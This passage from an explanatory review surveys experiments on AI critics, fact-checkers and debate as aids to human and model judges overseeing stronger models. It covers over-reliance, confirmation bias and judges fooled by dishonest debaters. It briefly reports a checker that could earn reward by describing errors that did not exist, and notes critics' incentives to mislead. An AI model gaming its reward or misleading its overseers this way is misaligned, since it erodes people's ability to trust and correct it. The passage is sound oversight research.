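| Misleading summaries: share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading summaries: valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model's summaries: at least one flaw reported | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Reviewers with critiques reported about 50% more flaws. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so the reviewers were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested. But they still missed the intended flaw more than half the time, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor.

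These reviewers could also have found many of the flaws without the critiques. They had the text and were told to read only as much as they needed. The experiment therefore mainly shows that critiques direct a reviewer's attention well. It is weaker evidence that critiques help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see the flaw.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could recognise poor answers better than they could explain what was wrong with them. They compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. The model either estimated directly whether each summary contained flaws, or wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the flaws it described were. The direct estimates led to better choices, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A critic may therefore fail to tell the reviewer about a flaw that it could in some sense detect.

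### Real and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, using human ratings of its critiques. To make those ratings reliable, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it.

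CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they did not know some of the specialised software involved. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

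The models also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Catching real bugs and reporting false ones went together, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to do both. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer imaginary or trivial problems, though still more than reviews people wrote alone. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any. They usefully filtered the critic's comments, but they usually would not have caught a bug that the critic missed.

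McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique judged in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques disagreed this strongly with the first rater only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, so the comparison makes the critic look more helpful than it was.

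In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 software developers, those who started from a ChatGPT review found more low-severity problems than those who worked alone. They did not find more high-severity problems or save time, according to the summary of the experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that the developers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. A critique can therefore make a reviewer worse at finding problems the critic missed.

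### Evidence or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI model's help are useful to a human reviewer. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical participant. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers gave people these 280 sentences and varied what they showed them of the fact-checker's work.

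Without help, participants were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. When they saw its search results and selected quotations, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%, although the second increase was not statistically significant. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, despite repeated warnings that it could be wrong.

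A reviewer can compare a quotation with the sentence being checked and draw a conclusion. But the reviewer can also accept a verdict without checking anything, and the reasoning that comes with it makes this more tempting. This is over-reliance, where the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI.

Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people with the quotations judged the least certain sentences and the AI judged the rest. Participants who had practised the task were right about 82.7% of all the sentences without help. For these participants, however, the quotations made no significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy.

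Reviewers also accept more errors when rejecting one takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong figures. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. An employer who wants errors reported should therefore avoid making rejection much more work than approval.

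Over-reliance can also make a model look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against these labels raised one of its scores by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

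Experts can resist bad advice under favourable conditions. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and comments. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, leaving 26 usable planted errors. Given one planted error and one sound score, the experts' ratings would identify the sound one about 77% of the time. The average error in the experts' own scores also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale.

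That improvement covers only the items where the researchers had not altered the AI's score, and the person who set the correct scores had seen the AI's comments. The planted errors were also at least two points away from the AI's original score, and the experts could confirm all of them from the video. The experts had also formed their own opinions first, but a reviewer who cannot do the task has no independent opinion to compare with the AI's.

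In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a model's reasoning about moral questions with errors inserted. They missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the conclusion than on whether they had noticed an error. A critic could help these readers most by pointing out what is missing, but the rules of Ought's film-review experiment did not allow this.

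### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Even 20 minutes of research may not help a reviewer who starts with the AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Participants first estimated the probability of each question's two possible answers. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and researched the question online. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate to check its answer.

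The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all its answers would have done at least as well.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Their written explanations may explain this. Several treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer, and one noted finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A non-expert who finds nothing against a legal argument after 20 minutes may not know what to look for.

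The suggestions were also poor critiques, and better ones might have produced a better result. The suggestions were questions to look into. They did not say what was wrong or provide a witness, so the participants still had to find the error themselves. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

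Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable chat model did better than either alone. On the exam questions, participants were most successful when they didn't consult the model. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But participants may have got much of their advantage by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

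A reviewer can use that strategy without being able to catch the model's errors, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the reviewer knows. It cannot explain the results on timed reading, where participants had no prior knowledge of the stories. On that task, the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and success.

### Naming the actual flaw

A judge can also correctly reject an output for the wrong reason. In an example from *Judging the Justification* (2026), two judgments correctly favored answer A over answer B. One identified B's conversion error. The other called B's result of "about 5 minutes" correct and favored A mainly for its presentation. A test that counted only verdicts would score both judgments as correct, but the second could leave a reader believing B's wrong result.

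To measure this difference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled problems with correct and flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, a companion to their study of confirmation bias. For most of the flawed solutions, experts had recorded where the error was or what it was. The problems came from medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law, surgery and Lojban. For the science problems, experts rewrote most of the flawed solutions so that they might fool a non-expert with time to search the internet.

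Each model had to say whether a solution was correct and, if it was flawed, identify the error that the experts had recorded. In the table, the verdict score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model accepts most of the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones. The other columns show how often the model identified the right error.

| | Verdict score, best model | Verdict score, expert | Error named, best model | Error named, expert |
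|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The verdict scores and the percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Comparing models on each measure is more informative. On the science problems, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at naming the error. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in other tests, where o3-mini's verdicts were competitive but its reasons seldom matched people's. Among the strongest models in those tests, verdict accuracy had levelled off, but the quality of their reasons still varied.

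Low scores for naming errors don't always mean the judge was wrong. In medicine, the expert score came from a single clinician, on a set of questions chosen because GPT-4 had got most of them wrong. A language model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Even with the correct science solution next to the flawed one, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the experts only 78.5% of the time on where the first error was.

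### Right verdict, wrong error

One part of *FindTheFlaws* contains arguments that correctly call a program faulty but misidentify the error. For example, a program might crash when its input is an empty list, but the argument might blame the way it sorts numbers. The judge had to say what was wrong with the argument. The best model matched the experts' explanation 40% of the time, and other programmers matched it 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues read some of the failures and found that models and people often overlooked faulty reasoning when it led to the right conclusion. The low agreement among programmers may also mean that some of these arguments have more than one fault.

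Such arguments can be common. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that annotators found problems with 323 of the dataset's 648 GPT-4 arguments that reach the right verdict about a program. GPT-4 had been told which verdict to argue for in some of them, so the figure doesn't show how often it would reason badly by itself.

This matters for harder problems because a judge may be relying on something that merely happens to accompany errors in easier ones. Suppose a judge rejects 90 of 100 faulty programs. It found the bug in 50 of them and rejected the other 40 for untidy code, which careless programmers also tend to write. If a more capable model writes tidy code with subtler bugs, the judge will catch at most 50 in 100. Checking the judge's reasons would have revealed this risk, which can't be seen from the 90 rejections alone.

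One can reply that a correct verdict is enough where errors of the same kind recur. A filter is meant to stop faulty programs, and untidiness remains a useful sign of faults if the same model keeps writing the same sort of program. The employer can count false passes on a labelled sample and doesn't need to know why the judge rejects a program. Requiring a diagnosis could even do harm if it leads the employer to ignore a correct rejection that the judge can't explain.

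This is a good argument for routine work. Recchia and colleagues accept that correct verdicts might seem sufficient, but think that correct verdicts alone give less reason to expect a method to keep working in new conditions. Performance on a labelled sample of current programs is weak evidence about performance on harder future programs, which nobody may be able to label. The argument also applies only to the decision to reject. If the reviewer's comments go back to the model for correction, a wrong diagnosis can make the output worse, as the blind judge's reports did in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

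Researchers who build checkers for mathematical proofs have started to require that a checker reject a flawed proof for the right reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a checker credit only if it identifies the same specific defect as expert referees, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also compares the errors a checker reports with those that experts marked. Training a checker on verdicts alone can encourage it to invent errors, and training critics to persuade a judge creates further incentives to mislead. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a model rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score could earn full reward while describing problems that didn't exist. Its developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. Like the reviewer, this second model has to confirm errors that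 another model claims to have found.

A reviewer who cannot confirm a critique on their own might let another model respond to it. In some experiments, however, a single critique provides most of the benefit of a full debate.

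## When does debate help a judge weaker than the debaters?

Debate has helped weak judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. It has also helped when the judge could see everything, provided that one debater was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked that debater's claims. In most other experiments, judges did about as well without a debate.

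The theorems about debate assume that the debaters argue as well as possible, but most of the experiments below used ordinary people or existing language models not trained to debate.

Many studies of debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. In the standard version, the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, however much the judge knew. This makes consultancy easy to beat, so it also matters whether judges do better with a debate than with no help.

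### Debates about a hidden text

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers at most 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. For each question, writers had picked short passages supporting a right answer and a wrong one, and written an argument for each. Workers did better when they saw the passages, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

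The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and the passages were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

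These judges could look for the answer in the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges could not read the story and had to rely on the debaters, who could show them short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In each round, the two debaters could together reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The participants were people, most of them from New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

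Many of the remaining errors in debate looked avoidable. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate before either side could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilful consultant would presumably do better. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, debate did no better than consultancy.

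Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, they generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. As before, the judge could not see the stories, but the debaters could quote from them.

| What the judge had | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
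|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | 89% (earlier study) |

People who read a debate did almost as well as people in the earlier study who had read the story, although that study's questions were somewhat harder to agree on. Making the debaters more persuasive made the model judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more, whereas making the consultant more persuasive made the judge less accurate. This supports the hope behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when either side can produce the sentence that refutes it.

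### When nothing is hidden

A judge who has not read the story gains evidence from every quotation. These experiments can't show whether debate also helps a judge who has all the evidence but cannot work out what follows from it. Helping that second judge is the harder problem for oversight, because future AI models' advantage over people will not come only from having read documents that people haven't.

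Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was a weaker model or, in some runs, an equally strong one.

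Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. On the questions with a hidden article, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but it did not beat the same judge when it could read the article. Where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Changing the number of rounds or asking the judge to reason step by step made little difference.

Much of debate's early success therefore came from giving the judge evidence. A developer who has the document can often do this more simply by handing it to the judge, as Kumar and colleagues did. Debate is more useful when the material is too long for the judge to read, as it may be for a person supervising a large software project, because each side then has a reason to point out the passages that matter.

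Debate's advantage over consultancy is less meaningful than it seems, because it partly reflects the harm done by the consultant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to a single AI model that tried to persuade them, as a consultant does. When they had little confidence in their own answer, the model was as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth.

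Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When they added an opponent, the judge became slightly worse at recognising a right choice and much better at recognising a wrong one. This favours debate even where it does not raise overall accuracy, because rewards from a judge that believes every consultant would reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

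The judges may also have been poorly prepared to judge debates. Developers train language models mainly to answer questions, and few training examples involve weighing opposing arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect this favoured the judge when it answered without a debate, and they suggest training judges on debates.

### A critic that can agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, changed the format so that no debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and both copies' speeches, then rules the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the comparison format, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

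Of the problems, 976 came from programming contests. The rest came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both kinds of problem, so the researchers knew which of the judge's verdicts were right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. The first combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted with the share of its acceptances that were right. The second does the same for incorrect solutions and rejections. A judge that always returns the same verdict scores poorly on macro-F1, as it does on balanced accuracy.

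| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 or +7.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
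| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are within the margin of error. The third pair has two figures because the result depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions urged the judge to be sceptical, so without a critic it rejected many correct programs. Simpler instructions improved the consultancy score and halved the benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler instructions, so the gains there may also be somewhat too high.

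In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the rate of false passes by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of false fails roughly unchanged. The drop in false passes is especially useful when the verdict serves as a reward. A consultant's speeches made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong solutions. The critic gave judges a specific reason to reject the wrong ones, such as an input on which the program fails.

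### When the critic knows more than the judge

Models are often better at checking solutions than at finding them, but this advantage isn't enough to make a critic useful. The debaters in all five pairs had it. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, yet debate failed in two of the pairs.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was also clearly more accurate than the judge. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's own verdicts, agree or disagree, with the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the problem and the solution. With gpt-oss the critic was slightly less accurate than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen models it was 0.7 points more accurate, so the judge had little or nothing to gain from the critic's opinion.

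Where debate helped, judges that had seen the critic's speech scored within three points of the critic itself. A developer could therefore have obtained nearly the same labels from the critic alone. The reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment did not test dishonest critics. Each critic was free to say what it thought, and most critic errors came from wrongly agreeing with the proposer. A critic that invented convincing objections would have been a harder test of the judge.

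### Testimony and claims to check

A judge can treat a critic's speech as testimony from someone who may know better, summarising it and weighing it against the proposer's. Or it can treat the speech as a set of claims about the solution and check them.

The companion article *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each. In one contest problem, the program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and has to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points. Each point's size is the number of points in the part of the tree that starts there, including the point itself. The sizes must add up to *s*.

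1. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*.
2. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs supplied with the problem and one easy case, found no error, and accepted the program.
3. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the top one.
4. The judge derived this limit for itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The top point has size 3 and the other two have size 1 each, so the total can't be less than 5. The program did not recognise the request as impossible, and the judge rejected it.

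Before the critic spoke, the judge had checked many cases, but only ones that the program handled well. It needed someone to tell it which case to try, and could then reach the right verdict with the programming skill it already had.

In the second example, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that was right for every *n* from 1 upwards but wrong for *n* = 0, as the critic correctly pointed out. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the row for *n* = 0 referred to a special rule that the program did not contain. In fact, the loop would not run for *n* = 0, and the program would print 4. The judge dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence, though following a few lines of code would have confirmed it.

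The researchers reviewed transcripts to find out how common this behaviour was, recording whether the judge had done its own checking. The table covers only correct verdicts.

| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
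| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less after a critic had spoken. They seem to have relied on the critic's speech instead of using it to guide their own checking, much as people relied on the AI's verdict in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. The judges' scores hardly changed, as we would expect if they repeated the opinion of a critic about as accurate as they were.

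This also makes it hard to tell how much the judge's checking matters. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no useful advantage and the judge seldom checked, so either alone would be enough to explain the failure. A judge that blindly copied a better critic would also have improved. Checking should matter most when a critic is sometimes wrong or misleading, and it is a judge's only protection against a critic that lies. The evidence that checking helped in this experiment comes mainly from reading the transcripts.

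### One critique is enough, on five pairs

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues ran a shorter version of the debate in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first speech. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in the short and full versions 94% to 99% of the time. Doubling the number of consultants did not produce a similar benefit on the programming problems, so the gain from debate did not come merely from more text to read.

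*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an earlier experiment with debaters trained to win, likewise found judges equally accurate after one round and after two. For a developer who wants a single verdict on each output, one independent critique takes less work than a debate and is about as good. In the proofs about debate, however, the later rounds reduce a long argument to one small step. Judges facing short programs and small grids had little need for that reduction, but longer tasks might still require it.

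Five pairs are very few to base a rule on. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs at the top by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The successful pairs also included the most capable models, so general ability may explain both the better critics and the more careful judges. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis.

It is sensible to test debate before relying on it for a new kind of task. The developer can label a small sample of outputs, measure whether the critic's verdicts are more accurate than the judge's, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says. However, labelled outputs are hardest to obtain where debate would be most useful.

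Trial debates ran into trouble even in mathematics. On problems with a single final answer, models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. The judge had to rule only on the answer, and a critic could expose a bad step without showing whether the answer was right.

### People who start with the wrong answer

A judge who lacks factual knowledge is an intermediate case between one who can't read the relevant text and one who finds a problem hard to reason about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technical subjects. One pair was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the country had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and then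 given up because the idea was not viable.

People chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single consultant. The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people in one debate experiment and 80 who questioned a consultant.

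| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people. The changes of mind are better evidence, since debate corrected almost five people for each one it misled. Consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected and still raised their confidence further.

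After a debate, people were still wrong more than two times in five, which is far too often for an overseer working alone. They were right more often when they were confident. In this and other debate experiments of the same design combined, 75% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but these were little more than a quarter of all judgments.

Combining votes also helped. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident people's votes more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate together made them more confident but no more accurate.

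### Model judges and borrowed beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges, with mixed results.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the drop for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. Despite the paper's title, the larger models remained far more accurate than the people. People gained more because they had more to learn. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little new information and could lead the models to abandon correct answers. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, no judge could have known the hidden story in advance, and both people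 and models gained.

To give the judges more room to improve, Carro and colleagues told each one to hold a general belief, which was true in half the cases and false in the other half. One such belief was that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall. Debate made it follow the assigned belief more closely, so its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false.

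Adding judges did not solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. Discussion improved accuracy in panels of seven that used different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, though the experiment can't show which of those differences helped.

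Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) got a different result in an earlier study of the same question, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims about the disease. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The mainstream and sceptical groups each gained about seven points from debate. People who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when a consultant argued against them.

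Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants and had it judge in their place. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after a debate when the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human participants.

The different kinds of belief probably explain much of the contrast with Carro and colleagues' results. In their study, the assigned belief almost determined the answer. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed can hardly accept that a government banned them from carrying passengers. Before the debate, 87% of the model judges' answers matched their assigned beliefs. In the COVID-19 study, a general view of masks or vaccines did not settle most specific claims. Sceptics were right about the claims almost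 as often as people with mainstream views (62.0% compared with 64.2%). The model could therefore adopt a persona and still use its own knowledge.

The instructions may also have affected the results. Carro and colleagues told their judges to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons to. A judge that kept its false belief may have just been playing its role well, in which case we would learn little about how it weighs evidence.

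The debaters also had different resources. Carro and colleagues relied on a debater more capable than the judges, while Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite. The COVID-19 debates could therefore give the judge new evidence, as the quotations from hidden stories had. These differences don't explain why GPT-4o was more accurate with a persona than without one. The study did not separate the effects of the persona's beliefs from those of its other personal details. Until someone does, a developer has little reason to expect the same gain on other subjects.

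### When a few fact-checks make a judge worse

A small experiment in April 2026 found that letting the judge verify a few of the debaters' claims can do harm, even though verification should help if debate works largely by supplying evidence.

The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of the governments, wars and trade of three fictional continents, along with 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated a right and a wrong answer for three rounds. The judge, which could not see the descriptions, was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

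The judge could ask a fact-checker about a limited number of claims. The fact-checker was another copy of the larger model and had the description. It could answer "yes" if the text supported the claim, "no" if the text contradicted it, or "not addressed". The table shows how often the judge picked the wrong answer.

| Fact-checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
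| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made about five times as many errors with two checks as with none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these errors.

In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, the fact-checker had first rejected a true or roughly true claim. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but not whether there was a dispute. The fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", so the honest debater appeared to have made something up.

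About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors began with a claim that was true but irrelevant. In the debate about the blockade, for example, the dishonest side might say that the rival country still controlled the mountain passes, which does not settle which economy came out ahead. If the judge checks the claim and finds it true, it may conclude that the dishonest side is reliable and should win.

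Both errors depend on the judge giving too much weight to one confirmed or rejected statement among the dozens in a debate. When the fact-checker gives only one answer, that answer is the judge's only information from outside the debate, so the judge can easily treat it as decisive. With more checks, the judge can weigh a mistaken "no" against other answers, which may be why the larger judge recovered.

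That recovery is uncertain because it comes from only 39 debates with 20 checks, while each of the other figures comes from 318 debates. A judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still make no errors in 39 debates about one time in seven. The rise from 1.9% to 9.4%, or from about 6 errors to 30, is much less likely to be chance, but it comes from one family of models, three invented worlds and a fact-checker that made avoidable mistakes.

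The larger judge was also right 98% of the time without any checks, which is suspiciously high given that it had never seen the texts. The honest debater may have argued much better, or the right answers may have been easy to recognise. For example, the right answer about the blockade cited specific figures for iron production and lost tolls, while the wrong one was vaguer. Showing the judge the two answers without a debate would have separated these explanations, but the experiment did not include that test. When a judge is already right 98% of the time, checks can raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points but could lower it by much more.

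The judge had to take the fact-checker's one-word answers on trust. The judge could not see the sentence behind a "no", and so could not notice that the sentence did not mention a dispute. In the hidden-story debates, quotations let judges read the words for themselves. A fact-checker that returned the relevant sentence would probably prevent many errors of the first kind. It would help much less with true statements that prove nothing, because the judge has to understand the argument to recognise them.

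## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the overseer?

A judge that is right about most outputs can become useless once its verdicts serve as the reward. As training makes the flaws it overlooks more common, its error rate on ordinary outputs no longer reliably predicts how often it will misjudge the trained model's outputs.

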